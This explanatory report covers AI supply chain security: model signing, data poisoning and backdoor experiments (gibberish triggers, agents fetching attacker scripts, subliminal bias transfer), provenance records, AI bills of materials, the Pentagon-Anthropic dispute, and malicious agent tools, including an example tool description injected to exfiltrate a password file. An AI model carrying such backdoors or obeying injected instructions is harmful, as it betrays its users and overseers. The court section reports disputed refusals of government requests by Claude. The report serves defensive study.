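People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy that someone else made. Quantization changes the stored weights, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the original. CoSAI asks for a new signature after every fine-tuning or conversion, and its second level would link each signature to the previous one, though the link would still be only a claim by whoever made the copy.

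An outsider could test the claim for a quantized copy by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. None fully described the software build that performed the conversion, which is needed to repeat it reliably.

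The build affects the result because of rounding. The usual quantization methods divide the weights into blocks and search for a scale for each block that keeps the error small. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. This difference can change the scale the search picks, and therefore the stored numbers. With default settings, an Apple computer and a Linux computer produced different files for three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai compared. Turning off the combined operation made the two computers' files identical in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in their test.

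They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they got one exact match. After they added the compiler setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched. All four repositories belong to one publisher, so the success rate elsewhere could be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that little information is missing and that publishers could easily provide it.

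The calibration file is an exception. It records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and the quantization program uses it to preserve precision in those weights. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one exactly even from the same sample text, so publishers would have to supply the file itself.

Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, evenly scattered changes could pass as rounding differences in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fewer changes can do harm if an attacker chooses them well. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by adjusting the numbers for one word, and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

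Under the proposed remedy, whoever quantizes a model would sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. This would expose a dishonest conversion but not a malicious original model, since an honest conversion would preserve the malicious behavior. It also wouldn't work for fine-tuning, since training the same model twice gives different weights.

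More simply, the original developer could quantize the model and sign those copies too. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers signatures on both full-precision and quantized weights. Users would then need to trust only the developer, but this would help only with versions the developer chose to make, not with the modified models from the November scan of Hugging Face.

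### What the public log reveals

Each entry in Sigstore's public log is permanent and identifies the signer. The entry does not reveal the weights, but it could show competitors that a particular team signed something on a particular date. If a pipeline signs, its identity includes the name of its repository, which might be the name of an unannounced project. An employee who signs with a work email address cannot have it removed later.

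Companies can avoid this by running a private Sigstore service, which `model-signing` has supported since its 1.1 releases, or by using certificates or plain keys. Either way, they give up a log that outsiders can inspect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as protection against a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name, but a private log protects outsiders only if they trust the company running it. A reasonable compromise is to sign internal versions privately and sign again through the public service on release, when the model's existence is no longer secret.

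### Replacing today's keys

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key and forge signatures. Google aims to move to algorithms that resist this by 2029, according to Transparency.dev's *trustfabric and post quantum*. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, would disallow the current algorithms by 2035.

The leading replacement, ML-DSA, produces much larger signatures. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives 3,309 bytes for one version, compared with about 70 for a common current algorithm. The difference is tiny relative to a model of many gigabytes, but it raises the cost of running a public log that stores signatures for a large part of the software industry.

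Sigstore discards its private keys after use, but the public keys remain in its certificates, so a quantum computer could recover the private ones. The GitHub user Hayden-IO points out that a forger would still have to enter each forged signature in the log, where the real owner could find it. Hayden-IO therefore proposes that the project protect the log first, by signing its regular summaries with both a current algorithm and ML-DSA. This would allow more time to upgrade the rest of the system, provided that somebody watches the log. It would not protect signatures made with plain keys or certificates, which never enter the log.

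The software is partly ready for post-quantum signatures. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the company made the algorithms in Sigstore's services configurable and wrote an implementation of ML-DSA. In June 2025 Sigstore said that its public service would wait for a well-tested version of ML-DSA in the standard library of Go, the language the service is written in. Publishers will eventually have to re-sign older models that people still use, and they will need to do so while users can still trust the old signatures to identify the right files. They won't need to change the weights, since the signature is a separate file.

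## Poisoned training data and what a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature made with `model-signing` shows that nobody has changed a model's files since the publisher signed them. But an outsider may already have influenced the model through its training data. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker who gets text into either collection can poison the model, teaching it something its developers did not intend. Poisoning often creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a backdoored model usually passes them.

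### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The amount of text increased with model size, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount.

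Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random word fragments. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016%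 of the largest's, yet they worked about equally well on both.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. No one knows whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. The main experiment also left out the fine-tuning that a commercial model would receive. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in an open model. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train away, and a real developer might not.

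Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the dataset at all, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a plausible route through public discussion pages, where an attacker can add text to other people's websites. It also presents a way to estimate whether such text survives web crawling and later filtering.

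### Backdoors that run commands

A year after the gibberish experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When it saw the trigger, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one memorised command is enough for many different attacks.

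The researchers tried two triggers. One was a row of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

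| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that said which command now belonged with a certain folder. Poison that imitated conversations with an assistant was much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than a belief about the world. The prose poison is also harder to spot when filtering data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

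### Number or percentage

The agent experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage determines the success rate. In one series of runs with the rare punctuation, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number and the percentage fell together.

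Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, which makes it easier to vary the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset separately. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison that makes a model reveal other contributors' training data. A hundred poisoned examples extracted a similar share of the data at dataset sizes from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

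In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They told one model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still began to name it as their favourite. When the subject was Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned answers.

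The two findings may be compatible. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor. A general bias in favor of Catholicism has no trigger, so every clean answer can weaken it.

### Detection since "Sleeper Agents"

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made persistent backdoors a prominent concern. The researchers fine-tuned a Claude model to misbehave on a trigger, for example by inserting flaws into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. The researchers planted them directly, which an outsider cannot do, whereas the 2026 agent experiment needed only text in the pretraining data.

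Defenders can now catch cruder poison by using language models to read entire datasets and question finished models. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a model judge found every example of an older attack that inserted the unusual word "BadMagick". Against their own attack, a judge given a full description of the method and the target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, comparable to the false-alarm rate on clean data. The attack survived 11 defences, one of which was random deletion, included for comparison. Even having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop it.

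Auditing the finished model worked better in simple cases. Direct questions exposed something odd in every test of models with a plain preference, but also raised suspicion in 30% of tests on clean models. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend examining a model's internals, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Their attack requires a lot of access, since half the dataset was poisoned even in the version with a trigger.

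### An honest signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the lab that makes `wavecast` also trains an agent for the shipping company's computers, using text from a public web crawl. The crawl contains poisoned comments, and nobody at the lab knows. The release engineer signs the finished agent. It passes every test in the acceptance rule, so the company installs it, along with the backdoor that the poisoned comments created.

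In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, an intruder controlled the release pipeline, so better account security could have prevented it. In this case nobody stole an account. The lab was entitled to publish the agent and deserved the company's trust, and the person who shaped the agent's behaviour never logged in to anything the lab controls. This is a problem for the claim that supply chain security now depends on establishing who published a part. The claim can hold only if it also covers the people who supplied the training data, and identifying them requires records of the training.

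### Signed records of each training step

One proposal is to sign a record at each step, so that a user can trace a finished model back through fine-tuning and pretraining to the datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of training claim.

| Claim | What the producer records |
|---|---|
| Data | The datasets, their versions and digests, and how the training sampled them |
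| Code | The training scripts, their configuration and their commits |
| Environment | Lock files, the digest of the container image, versions of critical libraries |
| Settings | The learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices |
| Hardware | The type of chip and the versions of its drivers |
| Run | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, digests of the resulting files |

A second set of claims concerns the release. It covers the model's name and digest, whether its format is safe to load, whether it comes with code, what scans and basic tests found, and which permissions it needs.

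Producers would put the training claims into in-toto attestations and sign them through Sigstore. Tan and colleagues do not specify who must sign, and their list treats the signing identity as optional. The signer could be the training team, the operator of the computing cluster or an outside auditor. A company would have to decide who must sign before it could write a policy, because a training team's statement about its own data is weaker evidence than one from a platform the team cannot alter.

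A gate then checks each artifact before it enters a trusted environment. It rejects unsafe formats, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans packages and files for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. For example, the gate would quarantine a model from a public hub if the model had no named signer and its format could run code on loading. If a sandbox run then showed unexpected network connections, the gate would block the model.

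The gate would probably allow the shipping company's agent because its paperwork is complete and truthful. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect backdoors. Their design's limits on what an admitted model can do, including its network access, would help more. The backdoored agent has to fetch a script from an outside address, and a network rule can block the connection even if nobody suspects the model.

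The gate is still only a design. Tan and colleagues plan to test it against a compromised package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and backdoored models. They will count how many steps of each attack trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score very well on that measure, so their planned counts of false alarms and policy exceptions will matter just as much.

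### Google's records of its datasets

Google has built part of such a system for its own use. Chaudhuri and colleagues described in 2024 a catalogue that gives every version of a dataset or model a permanent identifier and stores its digest, owner and location. The programs that load data use these identifiers, so each training job is linked to the exact version it read. When a team cleans a dataset, the recommended practice is to save the result as a new dataset with its own record, linked to the original.

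Recording every use of the data is difficult. Google can log each use in the loading programs, but engineers may read data in other ways. Low-level storage logs capture every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model a file belonged to. The most complete method is to run each job in a sandbox that allows only declared inputs, but this works only if the organisation makes all its teams use it.

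Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledged that their data records did not yet protect the data from tampering, and that they had not decided how detailed the records should be. The simplest record gives only a dataset's address. If investigators later find a poisoned comment, they can learn from such a record that a model used a certain web crawl, but not whether the crawl contained the comment.

The most detailed option covers every example, for instance with a hash tree. The developer computes a digest of each example, combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one digest is left, which the developer signs. To prove that a given example was in the set, the developer supplies the digests that connect it to the top. A set of $N$ examples requires about $\log_2 N$ digests, so a billion examples require about 30, or less than a kilobyte. The method matches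 only exact copies, so if a cleaning program altered the comment by one character, investigators would also need the record of that cleaning step.

### Why nobody can simply rebuild the model

Repeating a training run gives different weights, so it cannot confirm a training record the way a repeated build can confirm a build record. The main cause is rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A training run adds up results from many chips, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first. Each step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but anyone repeating the run would also need matching hardware and software.

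Cost is the other obstacle. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, this gives:

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 19 months, and the leading commercial models are far larger. The instructions may also be incomplete. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that training often includes improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that some tools let engineers load new data into a running job.

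Rebuilding a model from its recorded training data tests whether the record is accurate, so it could expose an insider who secretly trained on something else. But if the recorded data was poisoned, even a perfect rebuild would reproduce the backdoor, so a match does not show that the data was clean.

A less demanding safeguard is to sign the checkpoints that developers save during training. Google's signing library can do this, which prevents an attacker from substituting a corrupted checkpoint after training is interrupted. Saved checkpoints might also help investigators work out when a backdoor appeared, and therefore which data to suspect. This would have worked for the gibberish backdoor, which emerged after a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents. It would have been less useful for the command-running backdoor, which barely showed until fine-tuning taught the model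 to act as an agent.

### What a record of the data is worth

Sceptics can fairly argue that provenance does not catch backdoors. The provenance record of a poisoned web crawl would be accurate and would look like that of a clean one. It would name the websites, but most comments on them are anonymous, and no lab could investigate every commenter.

Supporters reply that records help once somebody has found a problem. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset. With signed links from each model to its parent models and datasets, a database query could have found the generators whose makers had kept records. Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise expect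 provenance to show quickly which models need analysis and retraining after an attack.

Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that SLSA and in-toto can represent the ancestry of a model with several parents from different organisations. An in-toto attestation can carry a custom claim that lists several parents, so the harder problem may be persuading every organisation in the chain to issue an attestation.

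A provenance record narrows the list of suspects more when an attack needs more poisoned data. If 250 documents from anywhere on the web are enough, the record helps very little. An attack like *Phantom Transfer*, which needs a large share of a fine-tuning dataset, must come from a major supplier or from someone with access to that supplier's data. A developer who knows which contractor delivered each batch would have only a few parties to investigate, and could vet them before accepting any data. Knowing the supplier is therefore much more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

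In both cases, somebody has to notice the backdoor before a recall can begin, and the record does not help anyone notice it. Hu and colleagues count the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but they consider it more practical to check each command before the agent runs it. This check does not require knowing the trigger, because the agent has to issue the harmful command to do any damage.

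## Bills of materials for AI and the laws that ask for them

When somebody discovers a poisoned dataset or a malicious package, every organisation that might use it must find out which of its systems contain it. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains, makes that search quicker. For ordinary software, it mostly lists packages and their versions. Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, points out that such a list can leave out an AI system's training data, pretrained models, weights and configuration. A bill of materials for AI adds these.

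### The entries for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the lab built the hypothetical `wavecast` by fine-tuning another company's model on ocean buoy measurements. The lab has not published a bill of materials, so the shipping company makes its own with a program that reads the model card, configuration file and weights.

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Saltmarsh AI | Declared on the model card |
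| Digest of the weights | A SHA-256 value | Inferred by hashing the file |
| Base model | `swell-base`, no version given | Declared on the model card |
| Digest of the base model | Blank | Unresolved |
| Fine-tuning data | Buoy records, 2015 to 2024 | Declared on the model card |
| Base model's training data | Blank | Unresolved |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Declared on the model card |
| Architecture | Transformer, 400 million parameters | Inferred from the configuration and weights |
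| Framework | `transformers`, with a version number | Inferred from the configuration |

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes kBs-aibom, a tool that labels each entry in a bill of materials as declared, inferred or unresolved and records where the evidence for it is. A declared entry repeats what the publisher wrote, an inferred entry is something the tool worked out from the files, and an unresolved entry is a gap.

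The company can rely on the digest because it can recompute it. The framework version is less certain, since the configuration file records the version that saved the model, and the company may run a different one. The supplier's name is only text on a web page, which an impostor could have typed.

Marking the gaps is useful because if the program left out the two unresolved rows, the list would look complete, and nobody would think to ask the lab which version of `swell-base` it had used. A score that counts filled rows can also mislead. This list scores seven out of nine, or 78%, and would score the same if the lab had lied about the buoy data.

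The lab could make a better list because it has the training pipeline. Ngo recommends recording the data's source, version and licence after preparing it, the settings and library versions during training, and the final files at deployment, with a digest and a signature. The lab should update the list whenever the model, its data or its dependencies change. The shipping company's kind of list, which Ngo calls "analyzed", is a fallback for organisations that have only the finished model.

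### Two formats and the information missing from both

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. Both began with ordinary software and later added AI. SPDX has profiles, or sets of fields, for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a machine learning format called ML-BOM. Koch says both cover models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance, so either could hold the list for `wavecast`. The choice may depend on a company's tools, since some, such as kBs-aibom, write CycloneDX.

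Neither format helps if nobody has the information to put in it. Ngo gives several reasons why entries go missing:

- Few tools can extract the details automatically from training pipelines and model files.
- Model cards follow no common standard and tend to omit the software packages, which a company needs to know to look up vulnerabilities.
- Organisations keep records of their data in systems that do not work together.
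- Producers withhold details of patient records, customer behaviour and other sensitive data.

Among the quantized models that Liu and Tsai examined, for example, no repository fully described the software build that had converted the weights.

For a closed model, Ngo expects a bill of materials to contain little more than the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so they could not check even the hash.

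Analysts inside an organisation can fill some of these gaps by reviewing a generated list and adding missing entries by hand. A producer with secret data can encrypt or redact part of the list and sign a statement about the rest. The customer then learns that a hidden entry exists, but still has to trust the producer about its contents.

An accurate list can also omit what a particular reader needs. A compliance team may want licences and data rights, while a security team needs digests and package versions. If the shipping company made its list only to satisfy its lawyers, its engineers might find it useless during an attack.

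### Finding affected systems

After the first attack on LiteLLM, a company with current bills of materials for all its systems could have searched those lists for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Without the lists, its engineers would have had to inspect each machine, including those where LiteLLM had been installed only as a dependency of another package.

The same search would have missed the larger exposure, because most of the organisations whose credentials turned up in the stolen data had run the poisoned Trivy scanner. A bill of materials would not normally list the scanner, since it does not become part of the product. To find those cases, a company would also need records of which tools its pipelines ran and when.

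A list can also become outdated between updates. If the company generates one for each monthly release but its installer fetches new packages every day, the list may still show a safe version of a package after a machine has installed a malicious one. Tools that examine running services can reduce this mismatch.

### What a list cannot prove

Like any attestation, a signed and versioned list can contain false information, because the lab could have recorded the wrong dataset by mistake or on purpose. Ngo overstates what the signature does by describing such a list as tamper-proof and as a way to verify the integrity of a model's inputs.

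Koch proposes a rule that limits what any piece of evidence can establish. In slightly simplified notation, for a piece of evidence $e$:

$$\text{Trusted}(e) = \text{Claimed}(e) \cap \text{Cap}(\text{source}(e))$$

$\text{Claimed}(e)$ is the set of properties that the evidence is claimed to show, and $\text{Cap}$ is the set that its kind of source can show. Only properties in both sets count.

Suppose the shipping company will let `wavecast` plan routes only if it knows the model's components, the forecasts are accurate to half a metre, and the chief navigator approves. A bill of materials can establish only the components. If someone adds a line stating that the forecasts are accurate, that line does not count, and Koch's strict version rejects the whole bill for including it. The company needs a test result for the accuracy and the navigator's own approval. All the evidence must refer to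 the same digest, so a test of the January version does not count for February's.

Koch has tested the accompanying software only on prepared scenarios, which do not show that the method works in production. The distinction between knowing what a model contains and having a good reason to use it is useful even without the software.

### Rules that ask for lists and documentation

The SolarWinds attack and the later discovery of a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, led governments to push for more openness about what software contains. Ngo writes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires organisations to track their software components with bills of materials.

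The EU's AI Act also requires information about general-purpose models. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) summarises the duties in Articles 53 and 55 as technical documentation, copyright compliance and transparency about training data. Much of this would be declared information in a bill of materials, since the developer is describing its own model.

Ngo cites a 2026 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-26-05, as another rule requiring bills of materials. Its title, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, suggests that agencies may have more discretion than Ngo's description implies.

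The US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on bills of materials in September 2025, endorsed by agencies in many countries. The guidance advises producers to generate these lists at several points in a product's life, using scanners during development and automated analysis for finished software. It covers software in general, and Ngo extends its advice to AI models.

Recording a supplier's name does not establish that the supplier published the file. A company that downloaded the fake OpenAI model from Hugging Face could have produced a bill of materials that looked in order, with "OpenAI" as the supplier and the file's correct digest. To detect the fake, it would have had to check a signature against an identity obtained from OpenAI. A regulator that wanted assurance about identity or provenance would therefore have to ask for evidence of that check as well as the bill of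 materials.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US procurement law also lets officials exclude a supplier from government systems as a "supply chain risk". In March 2026 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, applied that label to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The department and the company were in a dispute over contract terms, and no one had found that Claude had been tampered with.

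US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

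On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

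Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might contain backdoors. He argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic a veto over operations. He also cited a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and what he called the company's hostile conduct in the press.

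Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new version to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

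The government offered no evidence against this technical account. On 17 March Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Any supplier of AI models could poison an update by training in a backdoor that ordinary tests would probably miss. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so what set Anthropic apart was whether officials trusted it. The Pentagon could avoid a bad update by keeping the version it had already tested, but it would then miss later improvements, as would a company that pins a Hugging Face model to one revision.

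### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
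| Written finding required | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice before exclusion | An explanation to committees of Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

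Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process. She relied partly on an email of 4 March, the day after the formal determination, in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

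The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk under § 4713. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

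Lin had given less weight to such refusals. The government's lawyers had repeatedly cited a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority read "manipulate" to include well-intentioned changes, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. It also held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to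 change Hegseth's mind.

The two readings of "supply chain risk" are compatible because the statutes differ. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin was also reviewing the orders of 27 February, which went well beyond the exclusion that the appeals court considered.

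In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that words such as "sabotage" in § 4713 limit "manipulate" to acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or be designated a security threat.

In terms of the acceptance rule, the Pentagon removed Anthropic from its policy $P$, the list of parties entitled to supply its software. The Pentagon knew who had made Claude, and a perfect signature or bill of materials would not have resolved the dispute. The case supports the claim that supply chain security now depends on whether a supplier deserves trust, but only in a broad sense, because tools for verifying identity played no part. It also complicates the question of whether a model behaves as intended, because Anthropic intended Claude to have limits that the Pentagon did not want. A model that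 worked exactly as Anthropic planned could still fail the Pentagon's test.

The exclusion has remained in force during the litigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused to suspend it in April, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

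On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, § 4713 will not apply to a supplier that openly limits how customers may use its product. If the September ruling stands, such limits can count as a supply chain risk when officials fear that the supplier will build them into the product.

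## Malicious tools and skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing code or sending email, through tools and accounts. The model can only produce text, so other software has to carry out each action. Strangers publish much of that software in public registries as tool servers or skills. Once a user connects one of these components, it can act with the agent's access to mail, files and accounts. Users usually decide separately whether to install a package and whether to grant it access, but installing an agent component often does both.

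### How an agent loads a tool or a skill

Tool servers communicate with agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Suppose the shipping company wants its agent to email customers through Postmark, a commercial email service.

1. An employee adds an email server to the agent's settings. The server may be an npm package that runs on her computer or a service at a web address. She also supplies the company's Postmark key.
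2. The agent program asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs the tool expects, such as a recipient and a subject.
3. The program adds the list to the text that the model reads.
4. When a task calls for an email, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
5. The server runs its own code with the company's key and returns a short result, which the model also reads.

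A tool's description can steer the model as well as inform it. An attacker could write a weather tool's description to include instructions to read the user's password file and pass its contents as the tool's "location" input. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, so these instructions could affect tasks unrelated to the weather.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an agent opens the main file, `SKILL.md`, when the skill seems relevant to a task, and opens further documents only when that file refers to them. The agent then follows the instructions using its own access. For OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that access covers the command line, the user's files, stored credentials, messaging accounts and the agent's long-term memory, according to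 the security company Snyk (2026).

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

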